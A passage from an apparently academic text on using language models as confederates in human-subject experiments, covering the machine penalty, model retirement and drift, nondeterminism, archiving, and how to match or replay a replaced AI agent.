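The same method could test the effect of a trait such as warmth. A language model would write warm or cold messages, and participants would either read them or hear them from a person acting as an echoborg. If warmth had the same effect in both groups, researchers could be more confident that text-based results apply face to face. But the speaker would soon realise which messages were warm, and might smile more while repeating them. An echoborg would therefore bring back some of the inconsistency that researchers hoped to avoid by replacing actors. The pauses would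 also be awkward, since the chatbots' replies took about four to six seconds to arrive.

### Small stakes and short acquaintances

Participants in Karpus and colleagues' games could win at most about $2, and people in the repeated game with GPT-5.2 received £14.89 on average. Someone who risks two dollars on a stranger may not risk a month's pay. Small stakes are a weakness of economic games in general, but they could also distort comparisons between people and machines. People might feel much guiltier about cheating a person out of a large sum than out of a dollar, but feel no guilt about cheating software out of any amount, in which case the machine penalty would grow with the stakes.

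Results also depend on whether participants actually interact with a partner. In the studies collected by Zhou and colleagues, participants who only imagined an interaction rated machines 0.71 standard deviations lower than people on qualities such as rapport and empathy. When the interaction was real, there was no significant difference. A vignette about an AI colleague may therefore exaggerate the gap between machines and people, and even a short conversation with a real chatbot is an improvement.

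More time with an AI partner could shrink the penalty further. In the repeated game without chat, the share of rounds in which both the participant and the AI cooperated rose from 34% in the first three games to 52% in the last three. A study that stopped after one game would have greatly underestimated how willing people became to cooperate with an AI.

People may also come to see an AI differently over time. In *Feeling Sorry for Someone?*, Kanero and Azmat (2026) had 184 people listen to short or long podcast episodes and told some of them that the hosts were AI. Those who were told saw the hosts as less able to act on their own intentions. Longer listening made people, especially empathic ones, more inclined to think the hosts could feel. However, the listeners couldn't talk with the hosts, and hearing even a long episode is very different from working with someone for a year.

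### When the real partner is an AI

All of this applies only when researchers want to learn about dealings between people. People now also deal with AI systems as customers, patients and colleagues, so a conversation with an openly labelled AI can be the situation researchers want to study. A bank testing whether customers trust a warm chatbot more than a neutral one should keep the machine penalty in its study, because its customers will have the same reaction.

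Aalborg University describes a meta-analysis of 327 studies, with 281,954 participants, on how customers respond to robots, chatbots and algorithms. *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents* (Miederer, 2026) reports that this and another meta-analysis found that customers react more negatively to automated agents than to human ones, but by less than researchers had assumed. Miederer attributes the negative reaction to customers being less familiar with automated agents. If that is right, the reaction should weaken as people get used to them, and results from a few years ago may already overstate it.

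The argument is good for studies of AI, but it doesn't solve the problem for a study that set out to learn about people and found that its participants hadn't believed the cover story. It also doesn't remove the other gaps listed in the table at the start of this section. A laboratory agent that plays a ten-round game for pocket money may differ as much from a bank's chatbot as from a colleague, so researchers still have to match the task, the stakes and the agent's behaviour to the situation they care about.

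In some cases, the machine penalty is the most important finding. Karpus and colleagues give the example of a cyclist who meets someone else's self-driving car in busy traffic. If the cyclist expects the car to give way and feels no guilt about cutting in front of it, the car's passengers will be delayed. An experiment with human drivers as confederates couldn't show how often that would happen.

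## Repeating an experiment when the model changes

A single study rarely settles a question, so other researchers need to be able to repeat it. When the study used an AI confederate, repeating it can mean rerunning the analysis on the original data, regenerating the agent's behaviour by giving the same model the same prompts, running the study with new participants, or testing the same trait with another model.

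Rerunning the analysis can expose a mistake in the calculations, but can't show whether the result was a fluke. Regenerating the agent's behaviour shows whether it was as the researchers described. Repeating the study shows whether new participants respond to that agent in the same way. Switching models shows whether the result depends on one model's way of being warm or selfish. Researchers call several of these "replication" or "reproducibility". Some disciplines swap the meanings of these terms (Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, 2026, *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research*), so it is clearer to say what was repeated.

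The options depend on what the original researchers kept. In this table, each archive also contains everything in the rows above it:

| Archive | Rerun the analysis | Regenerate the agent | Use new participants | Try another model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Data and code** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **Transcripts** | Yes, and rescore the messages | No | Only by replaying the agent's side | Only with a newly written prompt |
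| **Prompts, settings and pilot scripts** | Yes | Until the model changes or retires | Until the model changes or retires | Yes |
| **The model's weights** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### How the original agent disappears

Companies retire their models quickly. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4o on 14 January 2027. The five-personality prisoner's dilemma, the study of deontological and utilitarian advice, and Ju and Aral's advertising experiment all used it. OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice for generally available models, but it announced this shutdown only three months ahead. Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o will be shut down with it.

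Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, according to its *Model deprecations*. It retired Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 30 November 2026, 14 months after releasing it. Peer review often takes longer than 60 days, so researchers may be unable to run an extra condition on the original model when a reviewer asks for one.

Anthropic acknowledges that retiring a model cuts off researchers who need it for comparative studies. It has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and hopes to make old models available again. Until it does, keeping the weights doesn't help anyone trying to repeat a study. Anthropic also removed the temperature setting from the version of its programming interface (API) dated 21 October 2026, so copying an older study's settings exactly now produces an error.

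A model can also change before its company retires it. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which companies serve models to customers. Every hour for more than four months, the team sent each endpoint the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to various next words. They flagged 37 suspected changes, of which 34 affected open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) hosted by other companies. None was at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When the team asked about some of the changes, two hosts replied, and neither would give details.

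This works out at 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a study that collects data for a month has about a 7% chance of a change partway through, and someone who repeats it a year later has about a 58% chance of using a changed model. These figures are rough because the rate varied a lot between companies. Some changes may also have been too small for a participant to notice, since the method detects new hardware as well as new weights.

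Models on consumer websites also follow instructions that the provider has written and users can't see. *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, by Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues, warns that the same model may therefore behave differently on a website and through an API. Chauvin and colleagues describe three incidents in 2025 in which the chatbot Grok ran on X with altered instructions. Its developer, xAI, blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. An AI confederate that relied on such a service could have suddenly started behaving differently, even though the researcher's own prompt hadn't changed.

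Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024), who developed alter_ego, conclude in *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments* that results from proprietary models are "strictly speaking not replicable". Their own results depended on the model version. When two copies of a model played each other, describing the game as a competition reduced cooperation more with GPT-4 than with GPT-3.5.

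### Different answers from an unchanged model

The same prompt often produces different text even at temperature zero, when a model always chooses the most probable next word and so should give the same answer every time. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, reports that a Qwen model gave 80 different answers when prompted 1,000 times at temperature zero with "Tell me about Richard Feynman". All 1,000 responses began with the same 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

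The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can affect the total. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004, which it rounds to 1,000. Adding a second 4 gives 1,000 again. But if it adds the two 4s first and then adds the 8 to 1,000, it gets 1,008, which it rounds to 1,010. A server processes many customers' requests together, and the number of requests affects the order of the additions. The model's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

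With software that always adds in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical. In a separate speed test, an improved version of this software took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes a similar option in open-source software, which researchers can use to run a stored model. Companies that host models don't guarantee identical answers, according to *GYROval* (2026).

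Setting the temperature to zero makes an agent more predictable, but it can also change how the agent tends to behave. A model that cooperates 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 will cooperate almost every time at zero.

Identical answers matter less for a confederate than for a model that classifies texts, because a confederate's conversations will differ anyway. A replicator mainly needs the agent to show the same range of behaviour. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, who study text classification, propose a standard of this kind, in which a replication succeeds if its results fall within margins set in advance, such as two standard deviations of the original average. A margin based on standard deviations is wider for an erratic agent, which makes that agent easier to match than a consistent one. A fixed margin, such as the 0.5 points on a warmth scale suggested earlier, avoids this.

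### Participants who have changed

Even if researchers use an exact copy of the agent, people in a later experiment will have different experience with AI. Someone who had barely used a chatbot in 2023 may talk to one every day by 2028. They may be quicker to suspect that "another participant" is software, or more comfortable trusting an AI.

A stored model lets researchers separate this from the effect of switching models. Suppose people in the original study sent $1.50 more to a warm agent than to a cold one. Two years later, another laboratory uses a new model and finds a difference of only $0.90. If it also randomly assigns some of its participants to the original model, and they send $1.10 more to the warm agent, the drop has two parts:

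1.50 − 0.90 = (1.50 − 1.10) + (1.10 − 0.90)

The new model accounts for $0.20 of the $0.60 drop. The other $0.40 comes from using different participants at a different time and place, or from chance. Measuring either amount precisely would take a very large study. If the original model had been unavailable, the laboratory would have seen only the total drop and might have wrongly attributed all of it to the new model.

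### What a human confederate leaves for others

Engel and colleagues' verdict is correct, but studies with human confederates don't meet that standard either. Nobody can rehire the students who gave the wrong answers in Asch's experiment, or return them to the age they were in 1951. Someone repeating a study might receive the following:

| | Human confederate | Retired commercial model | Stored open-weight model |
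|---|---|---|---|
| **Instructions** | Script and training notes | Exact prompts and settings | Exact prompts and settings |
| **Record of each session** | Often partial, unless someone filmed it | Every message | Every message |
| **Original performer** | Rarely available | No | Yes |
| **Replacement** | Another person | Another model | None needed |

Timoneda and Vallejo Vera make a similar argument about people who classify texts. Two trained coders often disagree, and one coder may disagree with their own decisions a year later. Their paper discusses a study by Barrie, Palmer and Spirling, who repeated the same classification tasks with language models over several months. The models' answers generally varied more between runs than those of online workers, but the answers of a Llama model run on the researchers' own computer varied less. Playing a character is harder than classifying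 texts, so this is only indirect evidence that a stored model would make a steadier confederate than a person.

A retired model leaves a better record than an actor does, but human confederates are easier to replace. An actor told to "be reserved but friendly" will probably behave within the normal range for people, whereas a new model may take the same instruction to an extreme.

### What to archive

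The best way to keep a study repeatable is to use an open-weight model and store a copy of it. Using a hosting company's copy isn't enough, as Chauvin and colleagues' results show. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is cheap to store, although running it requires expensive hardware. The archive should contain:

1. The weights, the exact version and date of the model, and details of the software and hardware that ran it.
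2. Everything the model received apart from participants' messages, including the prompt for each condition, hidden reminders and settings, along with the code for any decision rule.
3. Every transcript, including those of failed sessions.
4. The pilot conversations, the scripts for the partners in them, the instructions for raters, and the scores for intended and unintended traits.
5. A rule for replacing the model, which the researchers registered publicly before the study began.

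Transcripts are easy to neglect. Feuerriegel and colleagues asked 80 experts which items a reporting checklist should require, and transcripts didn't get the necessary two-thirds of the votes, so they are only optional. That may be reasonable when a model has only helped to sort survey answers, but in a study with an AI confederate, the transcript is the only full record of what each participant experienced, and nobody can recreate it once the model is gone. In October 2026, someone asked on OpenAI's developer forum for old outputs from a 2023 version of GPT-3.5, and a month later nobody had replied. Because participants may reveal private information to an agent, researchers should ask permission to share the transcripts and remove personal details before sharing them.

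Files on popular sharing sites can change or vanish too. Timoneda and Vallejo Vera recommend giving each archived version a permanent identifier, such as a DOI.

Some studies need a commercial model, perhaps because no open model plays the part well enough. Researchers should then choose a dated version, since OpenAI silently updates models with "latest" in their names. They should also save the model name that the provider returns with each reply. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) did this for 5,745 trials, but warns that an unchanged name doesn't prove the model stayed the same. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* also recommends fixing the random seed, although this doesn't guarantee identical outputs.

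Monitoring the model during data collection is cheap. Chauvin and colleagues estimate that their hourly test would cost 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. The test requires the model's word probabilities, and 23% of the endpoints they could reach on a large marketplace provided them. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the model's ordinary replies.

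The replacement rule matters most if the provider retires a model partway through a study. It might read: "If the provider announces a shutdown, we will test models X and Y, in that order, and use the first that passes our original pilot. We will assign equal numbers of participants to the warm and cold agents with each model, and report the results for each model both separately and together. If neither model passes, we will stop recruiting." Registering this rule in advance, like the rules for excluding sessions, keeps the results from influencing the choice of replacement.

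### Matching a replacement on its behaviour

When a new model replaces the one used as an AI confederate, someone repeating the study should keep the partner's behaviour the same, even if that requires a different prompt. The prompt is only a way to produce a partner with a certain trait. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* recommends something closer to reusing the old prompt, with independent teams running the same specification on different or later models. This makes sense when the model itself is being studied, because its reaction to the prompt is then the result.

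Different models often behave differently when given the same prompt. The same trait prompt makes some more cooperative than others, and Phelps and Russell found some variation even among three versions of GPT-3.5. Models also differ when they aren't given a persona. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (2026) compared ten models with people in games about dividing money. Four were consistently more generous than people, two were consistently less so, and the other four varied with the amount at stake.

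Suppose the original study used level 3 ("unkind") for the cold agent and level 7 ("kind") for the warm one, on the nine-level scale described earlier. To replace the model, the researcher runs the new one at all nine levels with the original scripted partners and has blind raters score its warmth from 1 to 7. These are some of the invented results:

| Level in the prompt | Original model | New model |
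|---|---|---|
| **2 (very unkind)** | 2.2 | 3.0 |
| **3 (unkind)** | **2.9** | 3.9 |
| **6 (a bit kind)** | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| **7 (kind)** | **5.6** | 6.2 |

With the old prompts, the new agents would differ by 2.3 points in warmth instead of 2.7, and both would be too warm. If the amount participants send rises steadily with warmth, the study would find an effect about 15% smaller, even though people responded to warmth as before. Levels 2 and 6 give scores of 3.0 and 5.7, each within 0.1 points of the original score, and keep the original 2.7-point gap.

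The raters may be stricter or more lenient than those in the original study, so they should score the archived pilot conversations and the new ones together, in random order, without knowing which model produced each one. This is possible even if the original model is no longer available, as long as someone kept the conversations. Because the best of nine levels may have scored well partly by luck, the researcher should then test the chosen settings again on new conversations. About 70 per setting should be enough, as in the original pilot.

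The new agents also have to match the old ones on unintended traits, message length and any moves the model chooses. If no single level is close enough, the researcher can mix levels, for instance by describing the agent as "kind" but only "a bit sympathetic". This may still fail. Anthropic admits that the strategies it suggests to people who miss a retired model "can only go so far" towards recreating the experience.

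Equal scores don't prove that the two partners are equivalent. One model may seem warm because it compliments participants and the other because it asks them questions, and participants may trust the second more. But the researcher must not adjust the prompt to make participants send the same amounts as before, because the replication would then succeed whether or not the original finding was true.

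### Replaying the agent's moves

If no replacement model passes, researchers can play back the original agent's side of a recorded session to new participants. This requires no model, and the partner's moves stay exactly the same whatever the new participant does.

However, the partner no longer reacts to the participant. In the earlier example, Ana played six rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with the strict partner, which copied her last move. Suppose Ben now gets a recording of that partner and cooperates every time:

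| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Ben earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Ben** | C | C | C | C | C | C | |
| **Recorded partner** | C | C | D | C | D | D | $9 |
| **Live strict partner** | C | C | C | C | C | C | $18 |

The partner defected in round 3 because Ana had defected in round 2. When the same move is replayed to Ben, who did nothing wrong, it looks like a betrayal. He earns half what he would have earned with the live partner, and can't do anything to win back its cooperation. If he stops trusting it, researchers learn little about how people respond to tit for tat.

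Conversations are even harder to replay. If Ben asks where his partner is from, the recorded reply may be about Ana's exam. A recording works better when everyone answers the same questions in the same order, as in the study of closeness that used answers collected beforehand. It also works for anything that happens before the participant first acts, such as an opening message that the participant reads before making a single decision in the trust game.

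Replaying an agent's recorded moves loses nothing if those moves never depended on the participant. This is true of the program described earlier that cooperated at random in 50% or 70% of rounds, as long as the players didn't talk. For other agents, researchers should choose recordings at random from many sessions so that the result doesn't depend on one unusual game. They should also not tell participants that the partner is responding live. They can truthfully say "Your partner's choices come from an earlier session", although people who know that their partner can't react have less reason to cooperate.
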